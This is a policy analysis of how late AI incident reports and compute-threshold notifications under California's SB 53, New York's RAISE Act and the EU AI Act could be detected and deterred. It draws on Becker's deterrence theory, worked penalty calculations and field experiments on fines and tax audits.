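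LawAI points out that California's whistleblower protections leave out contractors and outside evaluators, although AI companies often use contractors for safety testing. Late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The state labor commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

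Incident reports are confidential, so an engineer who sees an incident may also not know whether the legal department has already reported it to Cal OES. LawAI expects this uncertainty to encourage companies to tell their staff about reports, so that employees do not go to the attorney general unnecessarily.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in its whistleblower chapter and its reporting duty. In the whistleblower chapter, a theft of model weights counts if it causes damage to property, but under the reporting duty it counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An employee who relies on the whistleblower definition could accuse a developer of hiding an incident that it never had to report.

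The EU's whistleblower protections cover more people. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive protects contractors as well as employees. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The AI Office has an online tool for anonymous tips.

#### Paying for information

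SB 53 and the EU directive protect informants but do not reward them. The obvious American model for rewards is the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million.

That formula would work badly in California. The maximum penalty for a single missing report is $1 million, which would not qualify under the SEC's minimum. Without the minimum, the informant could receive at most $300,000, which is not much for someone who may be giving up a career in a small, well-paid industry. By contrast, 10% of a €600 million European fine would be €60 million. A state that wanted to pay for information about late reports would probably need a fixed reward or much higher penalties.

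Rewards for reporting a missed deadline could also encourage people to wait until the deadline has passed. Under California's 15-day rule, an informant who came forward ten days after a discovery would have no violation to report, but one who waited another week could earn a reward if the developer still had not reported it. A legislature could reduce this problem by paying only employees who had first warned the company, with an exception for those who had good reason to fear retaliation.

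### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission stronger investigative tools than SB 53 gives any authority in California. The information request is the most useful of these for proving what a provider knew. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation includes the model's training compute and training time, and the further information could include chip contracts, incident tickets and messages between engineers.

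In the factory case, the Commission could ask for every internal message about the machine between 1 and 20 March. A message from 4 March containing the words "this was our model" would establish the date.

The Commission can also test the model itself if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The implementing regulation lets the Commission request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity.

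An evaluation can show that a model has dangerous capabilities, or that it could have sent the commands that injured the worker, but it provides little evidence of when events happened. Request logs on the hosting infrastructure are dated, but a provider would reasonably object if evaluators used their access to search its email. The information request is the better way to obtain that email.

The Commission can use these powers without first opening a fining case. It can also begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal discussion with the provider. But a request must state its purpose, and the Commission is unlikely to ask for messages about an incident it has never heard of.

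#### The scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, can give the AI Office a reason to question a provider. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground covers a model whose provider should have notified the Commission and did not.

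An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can draw on information the panel gathered itself. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. The European Commission's (2025) rules for the panel also call for a secure interface through which the panel can send alerts and evidence. The panel can separately ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

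A panel of researchers should be good at noticing when a new model looks too capable to have been trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It is much less likely to hear about a single incident inside a company, and it has no special way of learning when the company found out about it. So its alerts will probably help a regulator more with missing Article 52 notices than with late incident reports.

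### Dating a compute threshold from outside

The duty to notify the Commission about a model's compute is the easiest one to check from outside, because the date when training passes 10^25 operations depends on physical quantities that outsiders can estimate. The calculation is

days to threshold = 10^25 ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × 86,400),

where utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

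Suppose a provider trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so they reach 10^25 operations in 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. A deadline two weeks after that would fall on about day 28.

The table shows how the dates change with utilization if training starts at midnight on Monday 4 January 2027. The last column uses the Commission's rule that a time period starts on the next working day.

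| Utilization | Days to 10^25 operations | Date of crossing | Two weeks after crossing | Last day under the Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.3 | Saturday 23 January | 6 February | Monday 8 February |
| 40% | 14.5 | Monday 18 January | 1 February | Tuesday 2 February |
| 50% | 11.6 | Friday 15 January | 29 January | Monday 1 February |

An outsider who knew everything except the utilization could therefore estimate the deadline to within about a week. But the number of chips is usually uncertain too. Analysts can estimate it from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and power use. For example, if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, a 28-megawatt data center could run 20,000 chips. However, the company might be using some of them to serve customers or train another model.

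If the number of chips is anywhere from 15,000 to 25,000, and utilization anywhere from 30% to 50%, the crossing could come anytime between day 9 and day 26. That range is longer than the two-week deadline, and it applies only if the outsider knows when training started. With an estimate this rough, an outsider can easily show that a notice is four months late but cannot prove that it came five days late.

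#### Working back from the release

Analysts can also estimate total compute from the model's design. For a standard language model, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) and each token (each word or piece of a word in the training data). Training a model with 200 billion parameters would take 10^25 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. This method needs no information about chips, but it doesn't show when training reached that total.

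A regulator can use a model's release date to estimate when training passed the threshold, since a company normally finishes training a model before releasing it. Suppose the model comes out on 1 June 2027 and its system card implies a total of 5 × 10^25 operations. After passing the threshold of 10^25, the provider still had to perform 4 × 10^25 operations. On 20,000 chips at 50% utilization, that takes about 46 days, so training passed the threshold by 15 April at the latest. The provider's last day to notify was then 30 April. If the Commission received the notice on 20 May, it was at least 20 days late. If utilization was lower, training passed the threshold earlier and the notice was even later. The argument fails if the provider used far more chips than the analyst thinks, because the remaining operations would then have taken less time.

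#### Why the deadline may be much earlier

The calculations so far count the two weeks from when training passes the threshold. For a planned run, the two weeks usually start earlier, once the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold.

Suppose the provider approved the January run on Tuesday 1 December 2026 and reserved all 20,000 chips for 60 days. The run would use about 4.1 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization, and even at 30% it would use 3.1 × 10^25, three times the threshold. The provider knew on 1 December that the model would pass the threshold, so its last day to notify was 16 December, before training began and 48 days before the deadline in the table.

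With this earlier trigger, the exact date of the crossing matters much less. The key evidence is now a budget approval or a chip contract, which outsiders rarely see but the Commission can request. A provider could reply that its plans were provisional and that it might have stopped the run early. That argument would be reasonable for a rough budget for next year, but weak for a signed contract for 20,000 chips. Outside estimates are therefore most useful for giving the Commission a reason to request the documents.

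Compute estimates matter in California as well, because SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law does not require anyone to announce that a model has passed that threshold. LawAI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI the only known large one. An attorney general who sued any other company might first have to prove that the law applied to it. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, SB 53 requires it to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

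### Subpoenas and audits in the states

SB 53 gives neither Cal OES nor the attorney general any power to inspect a developer. However, California's Government Code lets the attorney general subpoena documents and testimony when investigating possible violations of the law, and New York's attorney general has similar powers. A subpoena can obtain the same tickets and messages as a European information request, and those records can prove when the developer knew. The company can challenge the subpoena in court, which may take months.

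Cal OES would be the first to notice signs that a report was late, such as a three-month gap between the incident and the filing. But it cannot sue, and SB 53 doesn't require it to alert the attorney general. Illinois will avoid this problem. Starting in 2028, developers there must send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the National Law Review.

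Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer complies with its own safety framework. The emergency management agency and the attorney general will get the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary.

An auditor with access to a company's incident tickets could establish that an incident happened and when the company discovered it, even if nobody had suspected a problem. Audits are the only channel available to the states that would regularly look for incidents unknown outside the company. However, an annual audit might not reveal until the following year that a report due in February was missed. The audit also concerns the safety framework rather than the reporting deadlines. Because the framework has to cover incident response, a careful auditor would compare some of the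 tickets with the reports sent to the state, but a less careful one might only check that a written procedure exists.

An audit's reliability also depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, included annual third-party audits and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. SB 53 has neither. A Michigan bill would require independent audits, as would the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. The federal bill would also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and create a uniform national standard, which might replace the state rules.

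### Comparing filings

A company that operates in California, New York and the EU may have to report the same incident in all three places. If the authorities compared the reports they received, a report filed in one place could reveal that another was late or missing. This would take the authorities little work, since the companies would already have written the reports.

Suppose that in the factory case the developer reports to New York on 7 March 2027, as the law there requires, but reports to California only on 1 April, claiming it discovered the incident on 20 March. The New York report shows that the developer had reasonable grounds to believe by 7 March that an incident had occurred. If that counts as discovery, California's deadline was 22 March and the report is ten days late. The developer would answer that a reasonable belief is not a discovery, but it would have to explain what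 it learned on 20 March that it had not already told New York.

A regulator can also discover a missing notification by comparing reports filed in different jurisdictions. Europe defines an incident more broadly than California does, so a European report with no Californian counterpart gives California a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation. Comparing New York's reports with California's should work better, since their definitions nearly match.

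The larger obstacle is that the authorities may not be able to see each other's files. SB 53's list of bodies that may receive incident reports does not mention the European Commission, and it is unclear whether a New York agency would count as one of the "appropriate state agencies". California and New York could probably avoid this problem by agreeing to exchange filing dates without the confidential details.

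California could also stop receiving the reports. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if that rule does not require a report to California. If Congress or a federal agency creates a suitable reporting system, a developer could choose to use it, and Cal OES would have nothing to compare unless the federal government shared the reports it received.

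### Can SB 53 be verified?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects California to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and warns that the state may enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases". It proposes mandatory third-party verification.

Supporters of the law answer that it follows a principle of "trust but verify". The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and which shaped SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues develop the idea in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that AI companies have most of the technical expertise. The state should therefore trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their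 claims. This keeps the rules flexible in a field where detailed requirements could quickly become outdated. One of the report's writers has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

The critics and the Carnegie report both accept that verification needs more than the law has produced so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the 2025 report's own statement that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The critics want the legislature to require verification, while the Carnegie report puts more weight on how California implements the existing law.

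The critics have the better argument on reporting deadlines. "Trust but verify" works well for claims about a model's safety, because an independent evaluator can run the tests again. But whether a report was late depends on when the developer's engineers learned of the incident, and a better evaluation system would do little to establish that. To find out, California would need to ask for the discovery date on its form, require developers to keep their incident records, and give someone the authority to inspect those records before a scandal breaks.

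## What deterrence theory says about penalties for delay

The chance of proving that a notification was late matters as much as the size of the penalty, because a company deciding whether to delay can calculate the expected penalty. This is the penalty times the probability that an authority detects the breach and punishes it. For example, a 10% chance of paying $50 million is an expected penalty of $5 million.

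### When delay pays

The standard analysis comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more benefit from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. He wrote the expected benefit as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment in money, Y is the income from the offense, and U measures how much the offender values a given income.

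A company that is indifferent to risk values a 10% chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. For such a company, the formula reduces to Y − pf. If it would earn Y₀ by notifying on time, its gain from delay is G = Y − Y₀, and delay pays whenever

G > p × f.

The penalty therefore deters delay only if the probability of punishment is higher than G ÷ f.

The gain from delaying a notification can be much larger than the cost of writing it. If a timely notification would have led the Commission to ask for a month of extra tests before a launch, the gain includes a month of sales.

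The probability p covers every step between the breach and the payment. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Commission learns of a delay, a 50% chance that it then opens a case instead of settling the matter informally, and a 70% chance that it proves negligence and wins in court. Then p is 10.5%. Even a very large fine can fail at the last step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon in March 2026, partly because the regulator had not assessed intent or negligence. The AI Act requires the Commission to establish intent or negligence.

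Attitudes to risk change the result somewhat. A cautious company is deterred more by a 1% chance of a $500 million fine than by a 50% chance of a $10 million one, even though the expected penalty is $5 million in both cases. Becker mentions a common belief among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model means that offenders like risk. His evidence concerned felonies such as robbery and burglary, so it is a poor guide to how a board of directors would behave.

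High penalties are also appealing in Becker's model because a fine only moves money from the offender to the state, while detection uses up the time of investigators and courts. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can save money by halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models AI companies and the regulators who check them. It reaches the same conclusion that a low detection rate requires stronger punishment, which in this model means slowing a company down or barring it from developing AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines make AI providers invest more in safety but reduce profits and perhaps slow adoption. Neither paper models a reporting deadline, so the calculations below apply Becker's condition directly.

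A state can make up for poor detection only by raising the penalty, and the caps in California and New York prevent that. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, a developer that gains more than $1 million from a delay comes out ahead even if the state catches every late report.

### A delay worth $30 million

Suppose a developer had revenue of $20 billion in the preceding year and would gain $30 million by notifying late. That gain equals about 13 hours of revenue, so launching a product a few days sooner could plausibly be worth as much.

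| Penalty | Amount | Probability of punishment at which delay stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| EU, maximum fine | $600 million | 5% |
| EU, half the maximum | $300 million | 10% |
| EU, a tenth of the maximum | $60 million | 50% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | None: too small even if certain |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | None: too small even if certain |
| California | $1 million | None: too small even if certain |

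Whether the European fine deters this delay depends on how high the Commission sets it. At the 10.5% probability calculated above, the fine would have to be about $286 million, nearly half the maximum.

In California and New York, a single penalty would not deter a developer that gains $30 million from delay, even if detection were certain. With a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be $300 million, which is 300 times California's cap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares New York's current maximum penalties with the original ones, which would not have helped much. The original $10 million maximum for a first violation is less than the gain, and the $30 million maximum for a later one would offset the gain only if the state punished every late report.

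*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) likewise argues that, in privacy law, a fine of one million euros does not deter a firm with billions in profit. A fixed sum is also hard to calibrate when developers differ so much in size, which is why *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official registers of AI models, favors fines based on turnover. The states' revenue threshold exempts small companies, but revenues above it still vary widely. A $1 million fine equals about 17.5 hours of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and about 7.5 minutes for one that earns $70 billion.

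Fast growth can weaken a percentage cap too. Suppose the developer's revenue is running at $70 billion a year, but its turnover for the preceding year was $20 billion. The European cap stays at $600 million, which is less than 0.9% of current annualized revenue. If the gain from delay has grown in proportion to revenue, to $105 million, the maximum fine deters only if the probability of punishment is above 17.5%. A fine of a tenth of the maximum would be less than the gain, so it would not deter even if punishment were certain. However, if the Commission decides the case after a full year at $70 billion, the cap will probably be $2.1 billion, and the required probability falls back to 5%.

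A slow case weakens deterrence because the company can use the money in the meantime. If it earns 15% a year on its funds, a $600 million fine in four years costs it the same as paying $343 million today. For the original $30 million gain, the probability of a fine needed to deter the company rises from 5% to about 8.7%.

State penalties can add up if a developer hides many incidents. For 80 separate unreported incidents, the maximum penalties total $80 million in California and $238 million in New York, if every violation after the first counts as a later one. If hiding all 80 is worth $30 million in total, deterrence requires a 37.5% chance of punishing the developer for all of them in California and about 12.6% in New York. If hiding each one is worth $30 million, the total gain is $2.4 billion, and even certain punishment would fall far short of it in either state. The example also overstates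 the likely penalties, because both states define a reportable incident so narrowly that a developer is unlikely to have 80.

A penalty that only cancels out the company's gain may be too small, because Becker's framework also counts the harm to other people. If a late report adds one percentage point to the chance of an incident that would cause $1 billion in damage, the expected harm rises by $10 million, which is ten times California's cap.

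### After the deadline has passed

A company that has already missed the deadline has to choose between reporting late and staying silent.

A flat penalty is the same however long the delay. If the penalty is $1 million, a company that reports on day 16 under California's 15-day rule may owe the full amount, and it would owe no more if the state discovered the violation two years later. If a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being punished, its expected penalty is $100,000. A flat penalty therefore gives a late company no reason to report, and may give it a reason not to.

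Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyze a scheme in which offenders who report themselves pay a sanction with certainty. The authority can set this sanction just below the expected penalty for silence. In the example above, a company that came forward would pay slightly less than $100,000, so the deterrent would barely weaken. The authority would save the expense of finding the company, and the company would avoid the risk of a larger penalty.

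A California court may set a lower penalty for a less severe violation, so it could treat a late but voluntary report far more leniently than silence. But SB 53 does not promise such a discount, and a company on day 16 cannot respond to a discount it doesn't know about. The Commission has more room to offer one because its cap is much higher. It could fine a company that comes forward $5 million and one that hides the same incident $200 million. This policy would work best if the Commission announced it in advance.

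US railways face an accruing penalty for late accident reports, meaning one that grows with each day of delay. Under the U.S. Code, each day that a breach of the accident-reporting rules continues is a separate violation, with a penalty of $500 to $25,000. The limit rises to $100,000 if gross negligence or a pattern of repeated violations has killed or injured someone, or put people in imminent danger. These are the statute's figures before adjustment for inflation. A report 60 days late could cost a railway between $30,000 and $1.5 million in an ordinary case. After 41 days, the railway's maximum penalty is higher than the maximum an AI developer faces in California for never reporting an incident.

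A daily penalty gives a railway that has missed the reporting deadline a reason to report today instead of tomorrow. But it can also discourage reporting if the company has already waited a long time, because the penalty for coming forward has grown too. Suppose the penalty is $25,000 a day and there is a 20% chance that the regulator discovers the breach 300 days after the deadline. Staying silent has an expected cost of $1.5 million. Reporting on day 10 costs $250,000, so the company reports. After day 60, reporting costs more than staying silent, and by day 100 it costs $2.5 million, so the company stays silent.

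Kaplow and Shavell's idea also solves this problem. If a company that came forward paid only a fifth of the daily rate, it would owe less than $1.5 million before day 300, and reporting would always be cheaper.

The daily rate also has to be high enough to outweigh what the company gains by delaying. Suppose a developer gains $500,000 for each day of delay and faces a 20% chance of punishment. The daily penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million, a hundred times the railways' ordinary maximum. The AI Act's periodic payments for AI systems could reach about $2.7 million a day for a company with a $20 billion turnover, which would be just enough, but they do not apply to overdue notifications about models.

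### The reward for not looking

A duty that begins when a company learns of an incident can make ignorance profitable.

Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million a year and would find four reportable incidents. Fixing the problems early would save the company $10 million, so without a duty to report, it would gain $8 million by installing the system. Now suppose the company must report each incident, and each report costs it $3 million in staff time, official questions and postponed sales. The system and the four reports would together cost $14 million, which is more than the $10 million saved, so the company would be better off without the system.

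Raising the penalty for late reports does not help here and may do some harm, because every discovery then carries a risk of a larger penalty.

*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, describes a similar problem with tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards, and may invest too little in finding hidden capabilities. Monitoring is also incomplete in practice, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. Coverage can be low for innocent reasons, such as cost, and an outside authority would find it hard to tell whether a developer was saving money or deliberately avoiding evidence of problems.

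A legislature can respond by requiring companies to look for incidents, as the AI Act does. It can also start the reporting period on the day a reasonably careful company would have found the incident, or stop a company from claiming that its managers were unaware of what its engineers knew. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code, on railway working hours, treats a railway as knowing the acts of its officers and agents. In the factory example, a similar rule would help to date the company's knowledge to 4 March, when the engineers found the logs.

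Europe's reporting rules remain weak on near misses. Under the Code of Practice, the provider itself assesses whether a near miss is important enough to undermine its justification for the model's systemic risk, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A provider that assesses its near misses superficially will have fewer to report to the AI Office.

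Providers will find it much harder to avoid an Article 52 notice through ignorance, because they have to pay for the computing power and few companies would overlook the expense. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. At the same price per operation, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 costs about $10 million.

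### Costs the formula leaves out

A company that delays may lose more than the legal penalty. If L stands for every other loss that follows when the delay comes to light, delay pays only if

G > p × (f + L).

With a 10% chance of detection and California's $1 million penalty, L would have to reach $299 million to deter the company from the $30 million delay. That is about 1.5% of its annual turnover, so other losses could conceivably deter the company even though the penalty alone would not.

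Damage to the developer's reputation is the most obvious of these losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* explains that customers might punish an unsafe developer because businesses that build on a model bear some of the costs when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. But customers can react only to what they know, and incident reports are confidential. L includes only the additional damage from the delay, and a customer who leaves because a model injured someone would probably have left even if the developer had reported on time. If the developer expects a timely report to leak, concern for its reputation may even make silence more attractive.

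Some companies will obey the law without making any such calculation. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* distinguishes firms that break the rules because they don't know them from well-informed firms with bad intentions. Better information may be enough to make the first group comply, but the second needs a credible threat. Large frontier developers can afford good lawyers, so few of their late reports will be due to ignorance of the law.

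An authority may also be able to order a company to act, and *AI Model Registries* recommends such orders, or injunctions, as the main way to enforce its proposed register. An order to file an overdue incident report would cost a developer little and leave it with the gain from the delay, but an order to stop a launch would be far more expensive. If one model brought in a quarter of the developer's $20 billion turnover, a 30-day block would cost about $411 million in sales, although the lost profit would be smaller. The Commission can block a model in urgent cases, but the states' penalty clauses contain no similar power.

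Victims can sue for their injuries under ordinary law. The state laws add little to these claims. A press release on the California Senate's website says SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, and the insurance publisher IRMI notes that the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place. In the factory example, suppose the same machine injured a second worker on 20 March. She could argue that a prompt report after 4 March would have prevented her injury, but she would have to persuade the court that the authority would have acted in time. Compensation for one serious injury can exceed $1 million. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over internal messages, which makes the state more likely to learn of the delay.

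A listed company has a further reason to be careful, because shareholders can sue if it misled them about something important. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in the share price wipes out $5 billion. If the delay alone caused that fall, a 0.6% chance of it would offset the $30 million gain. But much of the fall would probably be a reaction to the incident itself. An unlisted developer also avoids most of this pressure.

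These costs could deter a company from hiding a major incident that is likely to become public. They do much less to deter a company from filing a confidential report three weeks late, since customers, victims and investors may never find out. Deterring ordinary delay therefore depends mostly on the statutory penalty, which is too small in California and New York.

### Whether heavy penalties backfire

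One objection to large penalties is that they give companies a reason to hide their breaches better. With a $600 million fine and a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $60 million, so a delay that gains the company $30 million is unprofitable. If the company can cut the chance to 4% by keeping the incident out of writing and limiting who knows about it, the expected penalty falls to $24 million, and delay becomes profitable as long as the secrecy costs less than $6 million. With a $1 million fine, the same precautions would reduce the expected penalty by only $60,000 and few companies would bother, so the objection applies mainly to Europe.

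Companies can also respond to penalties while staying within the letter of the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this "avoision" and argues that the AI Act makes it attractive because compliance is expensive and the penalties are heavy. For incident reports, it could mean defining incidents narrowly and keeping a lawyer's memo to justify each decision not to report.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that India is the only country in its sample to deliberately separate reporting from punishment. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database aim to let companies report without the threat of a penalty, and a set of recommendations for its financial sector calls for a "tolerant, good-faith approach". This makes sense for voluntary reports of minor problems, but it removes one of the main reasons to report a serious incident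 that a company would prefer to hide. A law could avoid this by barring the use of a timely report against the company that filed it, while still penalizing failure to report.

Heavy penalties may also produce trivial reports. A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies will compare the cost of reporting it with the expected penalty for silence. Suppose a report costs $50,000 and a company that fails to file a required one has a 10% chance of being fined. If the fine is $600 million, the company should report any event with more than a 1 in 1,200 chance of qualifying. If the fine is $1 million, it should report only events that are more likely than not to qualify.

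The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine near the maximum for a misjudged borderline case. If companies expected a $6 million fine in such cases, they would report events with more than about an 8% chance of qualifying, which seems reasonably cautious. Regulators can also overdo enforcement. In *Both eyes open*, regulators with too strong an incentive to catch companies punish some that society would prefer to leave alone.

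Still, too few reports seems a greater danger than too many. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a reporting system equipped to deal with underreporting. Frontier developers are few and a first report can be short, so a small office could read a fair number of unnecessary reports.

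## Experiments on fines, audits and false reporting

Becker's condition predicts that people break a rule less often when the expected penalty rises. Three field experiments tested parts of that prediction on parents, taxpayers and factories. In each, researchers changed the rules or enforcement for a randomly chosen group and compared its behavior with everyone else's.

### A fine that parents treated as a price

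*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents picking up their children late from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centers closed at 16:00, but the parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they came late. In practice, a teacher waited with the child.

The researchers first counted late collections for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six of the centers, chosen at random. A parent who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. After twelve weeks they removed the fine without explanation and counted for four more weeks. The table gives the average number of late collections per center per week.

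| | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | All twelve weeks of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled across the six centers that fined parents for them, and rose at every one. These centers had about 34 children each on average. If every child attended five days a week, the share of pickups that were late rose from about 5% to about 10%.

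Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data are not enough to choose between them. One is that parents learned from the fine how lateness would be punished. Before it, a parent might have worried that repeated lateness would get the child excluded. Afterwards, 10 shekels looked like the worst that could happen. The other is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favor, which they should not abuse. After the fine, they saw the waiting as a service they could buy as often as they liked.

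In a related experiment, the same researchers paid people a flat fee to answer questions from an IQ test. Those also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

The information explanation applies more easily to an AI company because it does not depend on anyone feeling guilty. A developer's lawyers can learn the worst possible legal penalty from a cap, much as the parents learned the worst they faced from the 10-shekel fine.

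California's $1 million cap is even smaller relative to the largest developers' income than the day-care fine was relative to parents' income. The fine of ten shekels was about 0.18% of the average gross monthly salary in Israel. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.06% of a month's revenue.

Parents also knew that the staff would see them arrive late, so a fine was almost certain. A developer that reports late is much more likely to pay nothing.

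The day-care fine was flat, like the state penalties. However, the researchers counted late pickups rather than minutes of delay, so the study doesn't show whether parents who were going to be late anyway stayed away longer. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centers charge a large fee that grows with the delay, and that few parents there seem to be late. This is a casual observation, but it fits the argument for accruing penalties.

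Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Their result is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about California's cap than about the European one.

The EU came closest to repeating the sequence in the day-care experiment, because its duty to notify took effect a year before its fines. But the maximum fine was already public, so when enforcement began, providers learned nothing new about the worst penalty they could face.

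### Attempts to repeat the result

Later tests have found weaker effects. In online surveys that described the day-care situation and a similar one about income tax, people said a fine would make them comply more, and they went back to their earlier answers when the imagined fine ended. This is the ordinary deterrent effect, although people's survey answers may differ from what they would actually do.

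In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group owed nothing for failing, another owed a low fine, and the third owed a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the fines made people who cared about others less likely to do the task and self-interested people more likely to do it.

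In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and the people who cared about others complied more. Kornhauser and colleagues conclude that a payment to the injured partner felt like a fair exchange, while a payment to an outsider felt like a punishment. This counts somewhat against applying the price argument to late notifications, since civil penalties go to the state, not to the people the delay endangered.

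*Crowding-out the in-group bias* (Hargreaves Heap, Levi and Ramalingam, 2020) reports a looser replication. Participants divided money between members of their own group and another group, and some had to pay a fine if they did not favor their own. The fine did not change average behavior, and its side effects disappeared when the researchers removed it. But participants who had favored their own group from the start, and so would never have owed the fine, began to favor their group less. The equivalent for notifications would be a developer that used to report promptly out of a sense of duty and becomes more careless once a penalty exists.

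*Fee vs Fine* tested a fee and a fine of equal value on people who could take money. People who had to pay the fee before taking money took less. The fine, charged afterwards, had no significant effect overall, because some people stopped taking money while others took more.

These tests suggest that small fines can backfire but more often have little effect on average. Either result is a problem for a state that relies on fines with a low cap.

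### Danish taxpayers and independent information

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that their finding might extend to taxes, and that announcing tougher enforcement might therefore not raise compliance. A much larger experiment in Denmark gives some evidence on this.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

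The audits showed that evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that no third party had reported. Neither had any effect on third-party-reported income, because there was almost no evasion to prevent.

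So the threat of enforcement worked in Denmark, at least where people were able to cheat. Unlike the day-care fine, which charged a small amount for something the staff could already see, the letters warned people that the authority was more likely to find out what they had done.

The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence than the test of the letters, because people were not randomly assigned a kind of income. Salaried workers may differ from small business owners, for example in honesty, and this may explain some of the gap in evasion. But honesty alone is unlikely to explain why there was almost no evasion wherever the authority already had the figure.

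Most incidents at AI companies resemble income that only the taxpayer reports. Danish employers report wages whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Victims and customers of an AI company may complain, but nobody outside the company routinely sends Cal OES a matching report.

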